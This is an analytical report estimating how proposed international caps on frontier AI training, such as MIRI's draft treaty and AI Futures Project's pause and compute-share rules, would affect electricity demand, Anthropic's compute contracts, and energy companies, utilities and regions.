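The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model.

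These limits are low. The midpoint estimate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is 22 times the 10²⁴ limit, and MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation pointed out that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are higher, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and that those laws only add duties for developers. MIRI chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year.

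If the treaty only limited the size of training runs, developers could still do many smaller ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is about 280,000 chip-hours. At the end of 2025, the five frontier developers were using roughly 3.7 million H100-equivalents for development, enough for some 115,000 runs of that size a year. The MIRI draft treaty prevents this by also banning research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, and by allowing only approved techniques in runs above 10²² operations. Developers would then have little use for most of their research chips. For calculating electricity demand, the draft is therefore best treated as a halt to development, although its best-known clause is a run limit.

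The draft treaty lets companies keep running existing models, such as current versions of ChatGPT, in monitored data centres. But two of its clauses could also reduce inference. One allows the treaty's council to limit yearly chip production to replacements and a modest expansion. The other requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot be sure what the chips are being used for.

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, would cap only the compute used in training, not the world's total compute as its title might suggest. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. The review also notes disagreement about whether such thresholds should count only pre-training or also include post-training and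 inference. A limit on training runs that counted only pre-training would exclude reinforcement learning, which may now be a large part of development.

The slowdown proposals of 2026 mostly limit how companies divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sets out several options for US regulation that could later become international. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. A longer-lasting option requires them to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the group's work, give an example of 80% for customers and 20% for research and development.

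Another of the group's options would bar companies from using any model less than about nine months old to automate AI research. That might slow progress considerably, but it doesn't directly limit compute, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce electricity use.

The group's larger international plan, Plan A, could even come with a huge rise in electricity use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China would move AI chips into data centres that each side can audit, and would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities over time. Companies could keep using existing models for inference, according to Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The world's compute would also keep growing, about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If chips kept getting 40% more efficient each year, that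 compute would need about 36 times as much power as in 2030.

Forethought objects that so much spare compute would make AI progress dangerously fast if the deal broke down. It leans towards the reverse approach, in which governments first ban new compute and chip factories and let software improve slowly. An electricity supplier would do very well under Plan A and badly under Forethought's alternative, although both plans are meant to slow AI down safely.

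| Proposal | What it limits | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Runs above 10²⁴ operations, post-training above 10²³, and research towards superintelligence | Allowed on existing models, at monitored sites |
| AI Futures Project, pause | All frontier development | The only permitted use of a company's compute |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | Development, to about 5% of compute plus 25% for published safety research | At least 70% of compute |
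| Rodriguez and Cox's example | Development, to 20% of compute | 80% of compute |
| Plan A | Capabilities, under a rising ceiling | Continues, with more chips |
| Forethought's alternative | New compute and chip factories | Limited by the existing stock of chips |

*What each proposal limits and how it treats inference.*

### The result for 2025 if freed chips stand idle

The simplest calculation multiplies three shares: the frontier developers' share of AI compute, development's share of their compute, and final runs' share of development compute. Multiplying the result by the 155 TWh of electricity that AI used in 2025 gives an estimate of how much final runs used.

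| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers' share of AI compute | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Development's share of their compute | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| **All frontier development, share of AI compute** | **19%** | **23%** | **27%** |
| Final runs' share of development | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| **Final runs, share of AI compute** | **1.9%** | **2.3%** | **6.1%** |
| Frontier development, at 155 TWh for all AI | 29 TWh | 35 TWh | 41 TWh |
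| As a share of data centre electricity (485 TWh) | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| As a share of all electricity (about 31,000 TWh) | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Final runs, at 155 TWh for all AI | 2.9 TWh | 3.5 TWh | 9.5 TWh |
| As a share of data centre electricity | 0.6% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| As a share of all electricity | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

*Electricity that a development halt or a ban on final runs would have removed in 2025, if every freed chip had been switched off.*

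The low figure for development comes from Epoch AI, which describes OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between development and inference. OpenAI's Microsoft bill implies a higher development share of 64%. The 23% for final runs is Denain and Wu's estimate for MiniMax, and it is probably too high for a frontier developer because MiniMax is a much smaller company.

These results are based on shares of compute rather than shares of electricity, but correcting for that changes them little. With the correction, the frontier developers used only about 35% of AI's electricity, or 55 TWh, and development took 65% of that instead of 60%, which comes to 36 TWh a year, an average of 4.1 GW. Final runs used about 3.6 TWh, or perhaps only 2 TWh judging by the largest known training runs.

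Data centre electricity use grew by 17%, or about 70 TWh, in 2025. Even if every freed chip had been switched off, a complete halt to frontier development would have undone only about six months of that growth, and a ban on final runs less than three weeks.

Requiring developers to use a minimum share of their chips to serve customers would have an effect between those of a ban on final training runs and a full pause. If a developer has 100 chips, with 40 serving users and 60 doing development, it could meet a 70% minimum by finding customers for 30 more chips or by giving up 43, so that the 40 serving users make up 70% of the 57 it keeps. It would have to give up 50 chips to meet an 80% minimum without new customers, and all 60 development chips under a full pause. If developers gained no customers and nobody else used the chips they gave up, the 70% rule would remove 26 TWh a year and the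 80% rule 30 TWh.

### Updating the result to 2026

A cap that began now would affect more electricity. The five frontier developers' share of AI compute probably rose from 38% to about 48% during 2026, averaging 43%. Company accounts don't show the share of that compute used for development falling much. If that share was 60%, frontier development took 26% of all AI compute.

If AI as a whole used 230 to 310 TWh in 2026, frontier development would use 60 to 80 TWh, roughly twice as much as in 2025. That would be about 0.2% of all electricity and, if ordinary computing grew slightly, 10–12% of data centre electricity.

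The electricity used by final training runs is harder to estimate for 2026. If they took a tenth of the electricity used for development, they would use 6 to 8 TWh, but their share may have fallen because the largest known run in mid-2026 was hardly larger than the largest in mid-2025. The calculations below use 2025 because its inputs are more certain. Doubling the results gives a reasonable estimate for 2026.

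### Where the freed chips would go

A freed chip saves its full electricity use only if its owner switches it off. A chip that stays on without work still draws perhaps a fifth of its rated power, and one that moves to another job may draw nearly as much as before. The electricity removed is

F × (1 − ρ ÷ r)

Here F is the electricity the chips used for development, ρ is the fraction of freed chips that are reused, and r is the ratio of a chip's average power in development to its average power in the new use. The working value of r is 1.25 for chips that move from development to serving users. With F at 36 TWh, a development halt removes 36 × (1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.25), or 22 TWh, if half the chips are reused, and 7 TWh if all of them are. Under a run limit, developers could move the chips to their own experiments, which probably draw about as much power. In that case r is 1, and the limit removes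 nothing if all the chips are reused.

Rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic leased Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Both suggest that most freed chips would be used for other work. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $6 an hour for each H100-equivalent, three times the usual rate. The true price must be lower because the lease also covers chips in Colossus 2, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

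Some customers already can't get all the compute they want. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, as saying there is "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even if this makes customers harder to serve. The digest concludes that Anthropic's usage limits result from a choice to protect research. A halt would remove the reason for that choice, and Anthropic could move research chips to waiting customers almost at once.

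The low cost of running a chip is an even stronger reason to expect reallocation. Electricity costs less than a twentieth of an H100's rental price, which is around $2 an hour. The owner has already paid for the chip and the building, so keeping it on would make sense even if rental prices fell steeply. Staff and maintenance raise the break-even price, but hardly to $2. Developers are in a similar position if they have promised to pay for chips whether or not they use them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Unless its contracts let it withdraw after a change in the law, Anthropic would want to use that compute or rent it to someone else.

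The market could also absorb the number of chips a cap would free. Frontier development probably uses about 29% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, so all other uses combined would have to grow by 40% to absorb that share. Global AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, or 40% in just over four months.

There are reasons to expect that other customers would not use all the chips freed by a halt. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the 2026 price rise, and they were buying compute partly for development. A halt would end that demand, so the price rise overstates other customers' demand for the chips. Some of those customers are start-ups that might lose funding because their investors expect AI to keep improving.

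The rules of the cap could also prevent reallocation. Under the AI Futures Project's pause, a company must leave idle any compute it does not use for outside customers. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the effect depends on whether the cloud companies could take them back and rent them to others. To verify compliance, inspectors might allow inference only on chips with slow connections between them, since large training runs need fast ones. The AI Futures Project warns that if the equipment for this is not ready when a treaty begins, countries might have to shut down the large majority of their AI chips for a time.

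A limit on training runs would mainly lead companies to shift compute to other work, since developers always have more experiments to try. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models, about 85% of the freed compute went to other models in development. At that rate, a ban on final runs would have removed only about 0.5 TWh of electricity demand in 2025.

If a treaty halted development but let the freed chips serve users, at least four-fifths of them would probably be back in use within a year. In that case, the halt would have removed 7 to 13 TWh in 2025, or 5–8% of AI's electricity, 1.5–2.7% of data centres' and no more than 0.04% of the world's. Energy suppliers would barely notice a change of that size worldwide, though it could be large at a particular site.

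### Today's demand and growth to 2030

A cap could reduce future growth in electricity demand by much more than it reduces today's demand. An owner keeps an existing chip on if it earns more than it costs to run, but a company buying a new chip also has to earn back the price of the chip and the building. If a halt cut chip rental prices by a quarter, which would roughly undo the 2026 rise, almost every existing chip would keep running, but companies might cancel new sites that were profitable only at the higher price.

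How many they would cancel is uncertain. Continuations, a commentator's blog, argues that a negotiated pause would let AI companies' revenue catch up with their investment. But a memory shortage may limit chip production through 2027. While it does, other buyers could take the chips a frontier developer no longer wanted, and total construction might hardly change. Epoch AI also points out that even flat spending would expand the stock of chips for years.

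The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030. Suppose the frontier developers use 60% of that, since their share has been rising, and divide it equally between development and serving users. Development would then use about 140 TWh, and final runs 14 TWh if they were still a tenth of development. The estimate for final runs may be too low, since EPRI's forecast implies 14 to 58 TWh for the largest run alone.

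The effect of a chip limit depends mainly on when it starts. If AI's electricity use grows by half each year, the chips in place at the end of 2026 would use about 285 TWh over a full year. A freeze at that level would remove 180 TWh of the 465 TWh projected for 2030. Training's share of demand doesn't affect this result, because the chips that the freeze kept out could have done any kind of work.

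The effect on electricity use also depends on how governments measure the limit. If they limit the number of chips, electricity use could rise as owners replace old chips with more powerful ones. If they limit computing capacity, electricity use would probably fall, because newer chips need less power for the same computing. The MIRI draft would slow that improvement because it restricts research into more efficient AI chips.

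| Cap | 2025, no reallocation | 2025, half | 2025, full | 2030, no reallocation | 2030, half | 2030, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on final runs | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| At least 70% of compute for customers | 26 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 48 | 16 |
| Development halt | 36 | 22 | 7 | 140 | 84 | 28 |
| Freeze on chips from the end of 2026 | – | – | – | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Shutdown of four-fifths of AI chips | 124 | 124 | 124 | 372 | 372 | 372 |

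*Electricity removed, in TWh a year, if demand for inference does not otherwise change. In 2030, "reallocation" includes chips that other buyers take in place of frontier developers. A freeze or a shutdown removes the same amount in every case because there are no freed chips to use.*

Halting development in 2025 would have cut data centre electricity use by 7.4% if none of the freed compute had been reallocated, 4.5% if half had been and 1.5% if all had been. In 2030, a halt would remove 15%, 9% and 3% of the IEA's projected 945 TWh in the same three cases. The 70% rule frees a smaller share of development compute in 2030 because serving users is assumed to take half of the developers' compute already.

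The total for 2030 is very uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW by 2031, even though it assumes shortages of chip-making equipment will slow annual growth from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. At an average draw of 65%, 370 GW of data centres would use about 2,100 TWh a year, more than four times the IEA's figure. If frontier development accounted for 30% of that, it would use 630 TWh, more than the IEA projects for all AI.

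### How a cap would change later demand for inference

The calculation so far assumes that people would use AI just as much with a cap as without one. But a lasting halt would change the models people can use, which could raise or lower demand for inference.

Better models attract users. According to Podcast Digest, Rao said that even ordinary consumers switch immediately when Anthropic releases a new top model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz links the slow growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with those of competitors.

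Both examples are weak evidence about a cap on all developers, because they show customers moving from one developer to another, which hardly affects total electricity use. Growth in new kinds of work is better evidence. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand was growing especially fast for coding and for agents that carry out long tasks. Earlier models were worse at this work, so people had less reason to pay for them. A halt in 2024 would probably have prevented much of this demand, and a halt now could prevent whatever demand the next models would create.

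New models can also be cheaper to run. Rao describes a threefold fall in serving costs with each new generation as normal. Cheaper models use less electricity per task but encourage people to do more tasks, and Podcast Digest interprets one of Anthropic's price cuts as a deliberate attempt to increase use. A halt would slow the fall in running costs but not end it. AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep making inference more efficient even during a full pause.

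Demand could rise because users can get better results from a weaker model by letting it do more computing. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that OpenAI's o1 model performed better when it had more time, and therefore more compute, to spend on a problem. A company that could not buy a better coding model might have the current one try each task five times and keep the best attempt. The chips freed by a halt would make this cheaper. The rule of thumb for trading training against inference suggests the increase could be large, at least on tasks valuable enough to justify the cost.

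Requiring developers to use a minimum share of their chips to serve customers would have a similar effect. Under the 70% rule, a developer can keep more chips for research only if it uses more chips for customers, so it would have a reason to cut prices, offer free use or let its models reason for longer.

If efficiency stays the same, the electricity used to serve customers is proportional to the number of tasks times the computing per task. In the 2030 example, the frontier developers use 140 TWh to serve customers. If a halt left them with half as many tasks as they would otherwise have had, it would remove another 70 TWh. If users also doubled the computing per task, the two changes would cancel out. If computing per task doubled while the number of tasks stayed the same, inference would use an extra 140 TWh, as much as the halt could remove by ending development.

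Which effect is larger probably depends on how long the halt lasts. In the first year or two, many companies would still be finding uses for existing models, and there would be too few chips to meet demand for inference. Chips freed from training would meet some of that demand, so inference would very likely grow. After several years, companies might start to run out of new uses for existing models, whereas without a halt newer models would have created more. A long halt is therefore more likely than a short one to reduce inference, but no source gives a figure for the reduction.

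### The inputs that matter most

For a development halt in 2025, reallocating the chips to other work changes the estimate more than any other input. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the central case, in which a halt removes 36 TWh and nobody reuses the chips.

| Input | Range | Electricity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of freed chips that find other work | 100% to 0% | 7–36 TWh |
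| All the electricity AI uses | 90–210 TWh | 21–49 TWh |
| Frontier developers' share of AI compute | 33–47% | 31–45 TWh |
| Development's share of their compute | 50–75% | 31–43 TWh |
| Power of a chip in development relative to one serving users | 0.9–2.3 | 31–43 TWh |

*How each input changes the effect of a development halt in 2025.*

The power ratio matters much more when chips are reallocated. At a ratio of 2.3, moving every freed chip to serving users would still cut demand by 24 TWh, because chips that serve users would be underused much of the time. At 0.9, the same move would raise demand by about 3 TWh. Better data on how busy inference chips are would therefore improve the estimate more than a more exact count of the frontier developers' chips would.

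For a run limit, the most important input after reallocation is the share of development that goes to final runs. A share of 5–20% gives 1.8–7.2 TWh in 2025. For any cap in 2030, AI's total electricity use matters at least as much as the details of the cap, because forecasts of that total differ by more than a factor of four.

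## Judging which energy interests would lose from a cap

A development halt would barely affect electricity suppliers as a whole if other users took over the freed chips. A single supplier could lose far more than the average, though, because the largest AI campuses are few and each uses as much power as a city. Investors also value energy companies partly on the sales they expect in the 2030s, so a cap could lower a company's value even if its current customers used as much electricity as before.

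### How to estimate exposure

An energy interest's exposure depends on how much of its AI load is frontier development, whether another user would take that capacity, who must keep paying if it stands idle, and how much of the interest's value rests on growth that nobody has built yet. The fraction of current revenue it would lose is roughly

A × d × (1 − ρ ÷ r) × (1 − m)

Here A is the share of its revenue from AI, d is the share of that AI load used for frontier development, and m is the fraction of lost sales that customers must still pay for under their contracts. As before, ρ is the fraction of freed chips reused and r is the power ratio between their old and new work.

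The fraction of its total value that it would lose also includes growth:

(1 − g) × loss of current revenue + g × c

where g is the share of its value that rests on unbuilt growth and c is the fraction of that growth the cap would cancel. The IEA's projection gives an idea of c. AI-focused data centres would use 310 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, and a development halt would remove 28 to 140 TWh of the 2030 total, depending on how many chips other buyers take. That is 9% to 45% of the growth.

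Suppose a power company gets 20% of its revenue from sites that frontier developers use, and 65% of the electricity at those sites goes to development. After a halt, four-fifths of the freed chips are put to other work, development having used 1.25 times as much power per chip as that work does. If contracts cover half of the remaining loss, the company would lose 2.3% of its current revenue. If 40% of its value rests on growth and the halt cancels a quarter of that growth, its value would fall by about 11%. Nearly nine-tenths of that fall would come from plants and sales that do not exist yet.

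### Four kinds of energy interest

The risk from a cap is most concentrated for a utility that serves one very large campus. Indiana Michigan Power, a regulated utility owned by American Electric Power, serves Amazon's New Carlisle campus, where Anthropic is the main user. At its late 2026 size, the campus would use about 7.6 TWh a year. About 5 TWh of that would go to development if Anthropic splits its work there the way frontier developers generally do, though the actual split could be very different. The utility would lose all 5 TWh of sales if the development chips stood idle, but only about 1 TWh if they all moved to serving users.

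Anthropic's customers would use some of that capacity. Other tenants would first have to adapt their software to Amazon's own chips, so finding new users for New Carlisle would be slightly harder than for a site full of Nvidia chips.

The utility also has some protection if the site stays empty. In February 2025 Indiana's regulators approved terms for the utility's new large customers that require contracts of at least 12 years and a minimum monthly charge based on 80% of the power capacity they reserve. Amazon's own contract may differ. Charges like these pay for the plants and wires the utility has built, and it would save on fuel for the electricity it didn't sell. But it would lose the profit on further expansion, since regulated utilities earn a return on what they build.

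Power producers that sell into a wide market depend much less on any one site. Constellation Energy, the largest US operator of nuclear plants, agreed in October 2026 to increase nuclear capacity for Google on PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Its executives said the extra output was equivalent to that of a large new reactor, according to Morningstar's *Utilities Up After Constellation, Google Deal* (2026). A 1 GW reactor running 90% of the time produces about 8 TWh a year. This one deal therefore adds about as much annual supply as the demand a training halt would have removed worldwide in 2025 if every freed chip had been reused.

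Halting frontier development in 2025 would have removed less than 1% of US electricity demand, even if all the development had taken place in the United States and every freed chip had stood idle. Constellation could sell the same electricity to someone else, but perhaps at a lower price. In a tight market, expensive plants that run only when demand is high set the price for everyone. A producer that sells 100 TWh a year at market prices of $50 per megawatt-hour would lose $150 million a year if the average price fell by 3%, even if it kept every customer. Fixed-price contracts would delay that loss until they expire.

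Makers of turbines and grid equipment sell almost nothing to existing data centres, so their sales to the sector depend almost entirely on its growth. In October 2025, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 62 GW of gas turbines and planned to build about 20 GW a year from the second half of 2026, so it already had about three years of work at that rate. On the IEA's projection, a halt to development would remove between 3 and 16 GW of average demand by 2030. If new gas turbines would otherwise have supplied all of that demand, 16 GW is less than one year of GE Vernova's planned output, before allowing for reserve capacity. On the much higher Europe 2031 forecast, frontier development would draw 72 GW on average, which is more than three years of output.

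Other buyers would probably take many of the turbines. *Siemens Energy muss den Boom jetzt abarbeiten* (2026), about GE Vernova's German competitor, describes gas turbines as scarce and grid equipment as needed worldwide. A queue of buyers keeps sales up for a few years, but prices could still fall, since they are high partly because buyers are competing for places in the queue.

Virginia, as a host region, depends heavily on data centres but probably much less on frontier training. Data centres use more than 25% of the state's electricity, and EPRI projects 41–59% by 2030. If frontier development accounts for the same share of data centre electricity in Virginia as it does worldwide, halting it in 2025 would have cut the state's electricity demand by 0.4% to 1.9%. The real figure is probably lower, because Virginia has many older data centres that do ordinary computing. The same calculation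 for 2030 gives 1% to 9%.

Regions gain more from construction work and local taxes than from electricity sales. Owners still pay taxes on buildings and equipment while chips are idle, at least until they remove the chips, but construction jobs end when building stops. Regions also gain less than the size of the sites suggests, because most states and localities offer tax breaks to attract them.

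| Interest | Ban on final runs | Development halt | Freeze on the number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power, from New Carlisle | Up to about 0.5 TWh of 7.6 TWh | 1–5 TWh, partly covered by contract | Keeps its load, loses expansion |
| Constellation | Too little to affect prices | Under 1% of US demand in 2025, with some effect on prices | Lower prices for years |
| GE Vernova | Almost nothing | 3–16 GW of average demand by 2030 | About 21 GW by 2030 |
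| Virginia | Up to 0.2% of the state's electricity | 0.4–1.9% in 2025, 1–9% in 2030 | Keeps today's load, loses most growth |

*What each example could lose. Upper figures assume that freed chips stand idle, and the New Carlisle and Virginia figures assume an average mix of work.*

### What Anthropic's contracts guarantee

AI companies have promised to pay for a great deal of computing capacity whether or not they need it. Anthropic's commitments are the best documented because its share filing discloses them. Published totals differ, partly because they count different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, based on the original filing of 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud purchases and as much as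 $750 billion with leased chips included.

The October filing left the total blank. An amendment on 2 November put it at $895.4 billion, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

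At least $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total, is very hard to escape. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimum payments, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity:

| Cloud company | Minimum | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None listed; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach by Amazon that it fails to fix |
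| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered |

*Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud companies.*

A legal limit on training is not one of these ways out, though the full contracts or a court might still excuse some payments if a government made the work illegal. Not all of the other 69% can be cancelled either. It includes $125.2 billion of rent over five years for data centres that partners will build and run for Anthropic.

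Lease terms vary widely between sites. According to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, either side can cancel the Colossus lease in Memphis on 90 days' notice, so the lease guarantees only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, at any time. The same analysis lists a 20-year lease of about 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky. A power supplier in Kentucky therefore has a much more secure customer than one in Memphis, though both sites serve the same developer.

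These payments go to the owners of chips and buildings, who then pay for electricity. Spread evenly, the three cloud minimums come to about $34 billion a year. If electricity makes up 4.5% of that, as it does for a rented H100, electricity suppliers would receive about $1.5 billion a year, but only if the chips were running or the suppliers' own contracts with the cloud companies required payment. The cloud companies receive the money only as they deliver the capacity, so the minimums do little for a power plant meant to serve a site that never opens.

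Anthropic also has to be able to pay. The amount due in the first year is slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, and the company had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments. If the $451.6 billion includes that first year, the remaining payments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, or 1.7 times annual revenue at that pace. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. Kahn notes that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and Anthropic warned investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

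A halt could help with this at first, because capacity used for research could be sold instead, but it could hurt later if growth had depended on better models. The contracts therefore protect well against a short pause but much less well against a permanent one.

### How energy shares reacted to doubts about AI

Share prices show which companies investors think depend on AI's growth. The largest fall came on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable model that had apparently needed far less compute than its American competitors. Nvidia fell 17%, and several energy companies fell further, with the US power producer Vistra down 28%, Constellation and GE Vernova down 21% each, and Siemens Energy down 20%. All had regained their earlier prices by October 2025, as cloud companies kept increasing their investment.

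No large change in electricity use followed, so investors were reacting to expected growth. If 40% of Constellation's value depended on AI growth, a 21% fall would mean investors wrote off about half of that growth in a day. The later recovery suggests they overreacted, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a binding limit.

A closer parallel to a cap came one weekend in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate global slowdown in AI development and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported it. On the following Monday, 14 September, Nvidia closed down 3.4%, but the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost only 0.5%, and more of its members rose than fell, according to AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026).

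*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an index of chip companies, which sell AI infrastructure, was down almost 6% that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy it, were up between 1.4% and 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that if AI progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building and profit from the data centres they already had. Turbine makers would then lose orders, although the cloud companies would keep buying electricity for their existing sites.

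Dan Ives, another analyst, expected spending to continue because Meta and other developers would use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. His argument is good for a voluntary slowdown by two companies, but much weaker when applied to an international cap, which would also bind Meta and the Chinese developers.

Siemens Energy's shares fell on the same day. Schlegel (2026), in *Siemens Energy*, links this to the warnings about AI, but wallstreetONLINE's *Schock-Prognose für Konkurrent von Siemens Energy* (2026) also cites an analyst's downgrade of GE Vernova. The shares were recovering by the Wednesday but remained well below their high for the year, according to *Siemens Energy nach dem Absturz* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) notes that high oil prices and bond yields were also pulling down the whole market.

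| Date | What raised or eased doubts | Energy shares | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model | Vistra −28%, Constellation −21%, GE Vernova −21%, Siemens Energy −20% | Few |
| 14 September 2026 | Calls for a slowdown | Siemens Energy fell | GE Vernova downgrade, bond yields, oil |
| 9 November 2026 | Constellation raised its earnings forecast | AI power shares rose | – |
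| 10 November 2026 | No new AI event | GE Vernova −6% in early trading | Profit-taking, inflation |
| 17 November 2026 | Doubts about data centre plans | Constellation down over 3.5% | Investors awaiting Nvidia's results and Anthropic's share sale |

*Episodes in which energy shares moved with expectations about AI.*

The November movements in power companies' share prices had more to do with data centres than with training. Moadel (2026), in *GE Vernova Declines 6% as AI Power Stocks Give Back Monday's Rally*, says Constellation's forecast eased worries about moratoriums on new data centres. A week later, power producers' shares fell again while traders waited for more evidence of demand, according to Morningstar's *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026).

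A share price reflects both the size of a possible loss and the chance that it happens, so none of these falls measures what a cap would cost. If investors think a cap would cut a company's value by 20% but see only a 10% chance of one, the shares should fall by 2%. Luria doubted in September that the slowdown was real, since no developer had announced a moratorium on training. A signed treaty could therefore cause a much larger fall than talk of a slowdown did.

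The wider utilities sector is a poor guide to AI risk. By early October 2026 it was down sharply for the year, even though traders expected electricity demand to keep rising. It fell largely because utilities are sensitive to bond yields, which were near a 24-year high according to Morningstar's *Utilities Flat as Traders Bet on Electricity Demand* (2026). Higher yields make power plants more expensive to finance, with or without a cap.

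### Would energy interests accept a cap?

The argument that energy interests could accept a cap on frontier training is that serving users would take up most of the freed capacity. A utility with minimum charges or a producer with a long contract might see no loss for years, and a limit on the size of training runs would barely affect either.

The opposite argument concerns finance. A gas plant can run for 30 years, far longer than an AI server. Whoever pays for a plant to serve a data centre is relying on demand from several future generations of chips. If models stopped improving, lenders might doubt that AI companies could earn enough to buy those chips. A producer could still sell its power to other customers, but perhaps not at a price that repays the loan. Governments share some of this risk. For example, the US Energy Department has offered Vistra a conditional loan of up to $4.2 billion.

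Both arguments are right, but about different assets. Owners of existing plants and wires have little to fear from a cap that allows inference, and they may gain if competitors cancel new plants. Equipment makers, developers of unbuilt plants and regions waiting for a data center campus have much more reason to resist. Large companies often belong to both groups. Constellation's existing reactors would keep running under a cap, but its shares rose sharply in October on a plan to expand them.

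Energy interests have little reason to fight a ban on very large training runs, some reason to fight a development halt, and a strong reason to fight a freeze on chips. But a supplier might oppose even a limit on training for fear that it would lead to a limit on chips, since a government that can verify and enforce the first has most of what it needs to impose the second.

These positions are inferred from what each group would gain or lose, not from a record of lobbying. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, spoke in October of rising global demand for electricity infrastructure, but he was talking about sales and took no position on training limits. Falling share prices are evidence about investors, not about what a company would tell a government.

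Opposition to data centres is a more immediate threat to energy interests than a cap. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a Heatmap survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that, after the midterm elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is more than the 148 GW of grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect all US data centres to need in 2030, so developers would probably never have built much of it even without the opposition.

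Some suppliers might accept a training cap if it made moratoriums on data centre construction less likely, but it probably wouldn't help much. Many opponents of data centres object to their effects on jobs, power grids and water, which are much the same whether a data centre trains models or serves users.

### Electricity customers who could gain

Households, factories and other businesses could benefit if electricity demand grew more slowly. EPRI projects that US demand will grow by 2% to 3.6% a year, depending on data centres, up from 0.8% a year from 2019 to 2024. In its highest case, the country has to build gas plants at more than twice the recent rate. Slower growth would leave more turbines and transformers for other buyers and reduce the pressure on power prices. A factory waiting for a grid connection might get one sooner.

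The savings depend on timing. If a cap came before a utility built plants for a new campus, its other customers would avoid the risk of paying for them. If it came afterwards and the campus closed, they might have to cover any costs that the data centre's contract did not. A large customer that pays its full share can also lower other customers' bills by helping to pay for shared wires and plants. EPRI did not analyse electricity rates, so its projections cannot show which effect would be larger.

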